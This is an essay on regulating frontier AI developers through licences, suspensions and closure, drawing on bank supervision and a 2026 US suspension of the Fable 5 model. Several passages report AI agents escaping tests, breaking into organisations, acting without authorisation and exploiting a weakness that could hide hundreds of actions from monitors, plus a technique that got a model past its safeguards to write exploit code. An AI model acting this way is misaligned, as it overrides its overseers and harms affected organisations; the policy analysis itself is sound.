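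A compulsory pause could put a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage than a voluntary one, because the regulator could also apply it to rivals. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Fear of falling behind is an obvious reason not to keep such a promise alone. If the regulator stopped similar training runs at every domestic developer, none would lose ground to another, although developers abroad might catch up.

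### What happened when Fable 5 went dark

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to want this result. If its findings are correct, the government suspended Fable for something that people could already do with its competitors. Commerce was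 willing to act against a large developer, and may have done so on rather weak grounds.

The suspension of Fable took less than five hours. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply shortly before 9:59 that evening.

The public had only had Fable for three days, however, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but people with access to a model don't necessarily need it. Few businesses can have depended on ChatGPT either when Italy's data protection authority blocked it in 2023, because it was only four months old. That block covered one country and lasted about four weeks, until OpenAI told users more about how it used their data and gave them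 a way to object. Both authorities acted while closure would still cause little disruption, as one would expect from the small model.

It is also unclear whether Commerce would have treated another developer the same way. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February because the company would not supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, received a request to limit its next model. The two cases are not fully comparable, because OpenAI had not yet released that model and there was nothing to withdraw. But a government that is in dispute with one developer and on good terms with the others may use its powers against the first for reasons that have little to do with safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports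 that the Commerce and Treasury secretaries helped to calm the dispute, which suggests that personal relations mattered to the outcome.

Anthropic did change its behaviour. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often, which is a drawback for customers. Commerce suspended the licence requirement but kept the right to restore it if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Uber took years to satisfy London's transport regulator, but it had to change how the whole company worked, while Anthropic mainly had to block one technique.

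### Can customers go elsewhere?

Customers have several good models to choose from. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 17 changes in which developer had the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. If the lead changes that often, the second-best model is probably good enough for most purposes. The Fable suspension supports this, since new chat sessions opened on the user's default model or on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac.

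Software was harder to move to another model than people were. Programs that specified Fable by name received an error message until someone rewrote them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that a business may also have to check that a replacement meets its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any industry standards. A person who wants help with a letter can switch in a minute, but a hospital might need months to test a new model.

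Rivals may also lack the capacity to replace a leading developer, even if they can overtake it. About 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products every week. If a government closed the company, its rivals would need enough chips to serve those people as well as their own customers, and they probably do not have that many to spare. They might be able to take over OpenAI's chips, but that would require the kind of planned handover that the FDIC arranges for banks.

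### Why closure is becoming harder

Dependence on the largest developers is growing. In June 2026 Anthropic was advertising a deal to give its model to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, and another to build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. By then it had given Mythos to about 200 organisations in fields such as power, water and health care, so that they could find flaws in their own software. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that when Commerce began to relax its order, it first restored Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable remained unavailable. Officials evidently considered who needed the model, even though those users had needed it for only a few months.

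Parts of the government use these models too. The National Security Agency reportedly kept using Mythos even though the Defense Department, which it is part of, had blacklisted Anthropic. A regulator may find it hard to close a company that supplies an intelligence agency, and the agencies that use its models would probably have a say in the decision. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency both had to approve Fable's return.

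Money is another source of dependence. The AZB reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If pension funds and millions of small investors buy those shares, closing either company would hurt many more innocent people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that President Trump's policies aim to sustain an AI boom that technology leaders say is driving the economy, and that he has dismissed those who want to slow AI down as "negative forces".

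Politicians are also under pressure to be stricter. According to Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters in one exit poll after the November elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Senate negotiators had already discussed letting Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But public anger about AI may not last if the government switches off a service that people use every day, and a developer could organise a petition as Uber did in London.

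The table gives the most likely result for each step, assuming a government had the legal power and good evidence of a serious breach. The last column is inference except where it mentions a case.

| Step | Who bears most of the cost | What customers could use instead | Would a government do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | The developer | The developer's existing models | Probably |
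| Refuse to allow the next version of a model | The developer | The current version | Probably |
| Withdraw a new model | The developer and its newest customers | An older model from the same developer | Yes, as the United States did with Fable 5 |
| Withdraw an established model | Businesses that built products on it | Another model, after testing | Only if the danger were grave |
| Close the developer | All its customers and employees | Rivals' models, if there are enough chips | Very unlikely |

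### When every developer has had a breach

Bank regulators are slower to act against a weak bank when other banks are weak too. AI regulators could soon have a similar problem with misconduct, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had comparable breaches in 2026. Their models got out of tests or reached systems they should not have accessed. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

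Suppose that suspending one developer's models would cause only 150 units of harm to others, because customers could move to its rivals. Suspending all four developers' models would cause 500 units of harm per developer suspended, because customers would have nowhere to go. If each suspension is worth 170 units, as in the small model, the regulator would be willing to suspend any one developer's models but not all four. It would then have to explain its choice, and the developer it chose would argue, perhaps correctly, that the others had done the same thing.

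Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June, when it said that the government's standard would stop almost every new release if applied to the whole industry. This is a reasonable objection to a bad standard. But it would also work against a good standard that every developer failed to meet, and it would become more persuasive as more developers failed.

The comparison with banking is imperfect. Unlike a failed bank, a developer that has had a breach can still serve a rival's customers. The breaches also probably happened because all the developers' models got better at hacking faster than their test environments became secure. There is no sign that any developer was careless because it expected the regulator to be lenient with them all. That could change if developers learn that no one is punished for a fault they all share.

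The regulator can more easily restrict training and testing, where the breaches took place. It could order all four developers to stop testing their models' hacking skills until they had secured their systems, and the public would still have access to every model already on the market. Punishing many firms at once is much harder when the penalty applies to released models.

If the regulator had to choose among released models, it could announce that it would act first against the developer with the worst record over the next six months. All developers would then have a reason to improve. This borrows from Martynova and colleagues' idea that a supervisor with limited capacity should threaten fewer banks. The approach would work only if the regulator could compare the records fairly, which would require much more information than developers now publish.

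### Would the regulator find out?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 breaches came from the developers or from investigators they let in. If a regulator depends on such disclosures, punishing one developer for being honest gives the others a reason to keep quiet.

Bank supervisors deal with this by examining banks directly. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should do the same with the developers of the most advanced models. By supervision he means giving officials both the power to gather information and considerable discretion over how to use it. Because such officials sometimes have little accountability, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where supervision could succeed, and where the goal is important enough to justify the risk of so much discretion. He concludes that AI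 meets this test.

Supervision would help a regulator detect violations, and officials who knew a developer well could estimate, before any dispute began, how much harm withdrawing each of its models would do. But the discretion that supervision gives officials also makes forbearance possible. Swiss supervisors recorded 382 points that Credit Suisse had to correct, and the bank still collapsed. Wills therefore makes a stronger case that supervision would find faults than that it would lead regulators to act on them.

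In 2026, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and discovered several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times. A supervisor with legal powers could have insisted on checking them.

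A government might struggle to hire people who can do this work. Smith notes that most experts in machine learning work in companies and universities, and thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. A slow or poorly staffed agency would have to rely on the developer's own account of what withdrawal would do, which the developer would have every reason to exaggerate.

### Permission that runs out

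A fixed-term licence is most useful if it expires while refusing to renew it would still do little harm to others, and with AI that period may be short. Suppose that withdrawing a newly released model would do 20 units of harm to others, and that this figure doubles every six months as more businesses adopt the model. The harm would be 80 units after one year and 320 after two. If the benefit of withdrawal were 170 units, the regulator could let a one-year licence lapse but would feel obliged to renew a two-year one.

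Developers may replace their models sooner than that. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, about one every 11 weeks. If each version needed its own permission, the developer would have to apply several times a year, and the regulator could refuse the next version while customers kept the current one.

A ban on new releases, which resembles the asset cap on Wells Fargo, may be the most usable sanction against a large developer. The developer would lose little in the first week but would fall further behind each month as its rivals improved. The regulator could wait without cutting off existing users.

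Refusing new versions has drawbacks, though. It does nothing about harm from the current version, and the new version may be safer than the one it would replace. A developer could also describe large changes as minor repairs. If five developers each released a new version of one model every 11 weeks, the regulator would have to review about 24 applications a year, many of them urgent.

Permission for training could expire in the same way. Smith proposes that developers test a model at regular intervals during training. A regulator could permit one stretch of training at a time and allow the next only if the tests went well. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it ran smaller training jobs to gather evidence about its models' behaviour before restarting the largest one. If a nervous official did nothing, the run would stop, so inaction would no longer favour the developer.

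### A fallback that works

The harm of withdrawing a model depends greatly on how easily its users can switch to another. The Fable suspension was a rough test of this. Chat users moved to an older model without much trouble, but programs that relied on Fable broke. Since the model returned, Anthropic has automatically redirected to Opus 4.8 any request that Fable's safety filter blocks, so it should be technically possible to redirect every request during a suspension.

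A licence could require each developer to keep an older, approved model ready, with enough chips to run it for every customer, and to switch customers over to it for an hour every few months. Customers would soon learn which of their programs failed on the older model, and could do the checks on data and industry standards in advance. The regulator would have the results of these drills, so a developer facing a real suspension would find it harder to claim that it would cause chaos.

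A fallback must not have the same problem that led the regulator to withdraw the licence. If thieves can get into a developer's data centres, its older models are no safer than its newest, so a hospital or a power company might need a second supplier. That would cost money, and requiring it of a company that uses AI to write advertisements would be wasteful, so a sensible rule would cover only services that people can't do without.

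### Continuity plans and their record

Large banks have to write resolution plans, or "living wills", and an AI developer could write something similar. The developer would need to specify which customers could not manage without its models, who would run those models if it lost its licence, how that operator would pay for chips and electricity, and who would guard the weights.

Banks' plans have a mixed record. Wells Fargo produced an acceptable one within months after the Fed restricted its expansion, so a regulator can get a serious plan from a large firm by penalising it for a poor one.

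A plan is much harder to carry out than to write. When Credit Suisse was failing, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover instead of a resolution. An untested plan may even do harm if it leads legislators to believe they have solved the too-big-to-fail problem.

Melbourne's casino regulator had a better approach, because it prepared for Crown's possible closure itself rather than relying on a document Crown had written. An AI regulator could also install a special manager in a developer that had lost its licence, as Melbourne's regulator did. Existing models would keep running under the manager while training stopped. This would do far less harm than switching everything off, but the manager would need help from the developer's engineers, some of whom might leave.

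### Who decides, and on what evidence?

In October 2026, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model. The government could act only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and only if the likely damage exceeded $1 billion or more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could start a case, and only a federal judge in Washington could order a model suspended, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

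Requiring a court order would have protected Anthropic in June, because Commerce would have had to show a judge that Amazon's findings created a risk on that scale. That looks unlikely if other models could do the same. The requirement would also make it harder for a government to punish a developer it dislikes.

But the draft would make forbearance more likely in other ways. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns future risk, so it doesn't require a past incident on that scale, but a developer could have a long series of breaches without ever clearly meeting it. The draft would also bar federal agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, and it would override some state laws. New York could threaten Standard Chartered in 2012 because it didn't need federal agencies to agree. Under Anthropic's draft,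 no other agency could step in if Commerce wanted to spare a developer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable", according to CNA, although he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Suspicion is still natural when a company writes the rules for its own punishment. Some power to block models is better for the public than none, but this power could still be narrower than the public needs, which would make it a case of weak capture.

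Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on their findings. Arthur Andersen's clients also paid for its audits, and an evaluator who reports a large developer may not expect to work for it again.

### Where the comparison with banks misleads

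Bank regulators must worry that threatening a charter will start a run. People who use an AI model have no savings in it, so they can wait for the outcome. This makes AI licences more like Uber's or Crown's, where the regulator can hold an open hearing and the firm can operate while it appeals. Some business customers would still leave a developer whose licence was in doubt, as Arthur Andersen's clients did, and investors might leave faster. The largest developers need a steady supply of new funding to pay for chips, so a threat to a licence could cause a crisis of confidence even though they have no depositors.

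Banking is a worse guide to irreversible harm. When a bank fails, the FDIC can repay insured depositors and sell the loans. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, withdrawing its licence will not bring the copies back. In the small model, most of the benefit of withdrawal (B) then disappears, and only its value as a deterrent remains. The regulator therefore has to act before the loss, usually on weaker evidence. It must also make sure that closing the developer doesn't lead to a theft, because employees who have lost their jobs still know the passwords.

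Closing a developer could also weaken defences against cybercrime. Banks use the AI model Mythos to find flaws in their software before criminals do. If a government withdrew the model because it was dangerous, banks would lose it at once, while any criminals with a stolen copy or a foreign equivalent could keep using it.

Finally, AI may do harm faster than a regulator can hold a hearing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are supposed to pause the work. Courts cannot act that quickly, so the public will depend on the developer for the first hours of an emergency, whatever the licensing rules are.

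A regulator could act within a day if the law let it suspend a model first and hold the hearing afterwards, much as the Comptroller can already put a national bank into receivership. The Fable order shows how such a power might be used on poor evidence, but the law could also make emergency suspensions expire. If the June order had lapsed after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, Commerce would have had to defend its evidence in court by 26 June, the day it began letting American institutions use Mythos again.
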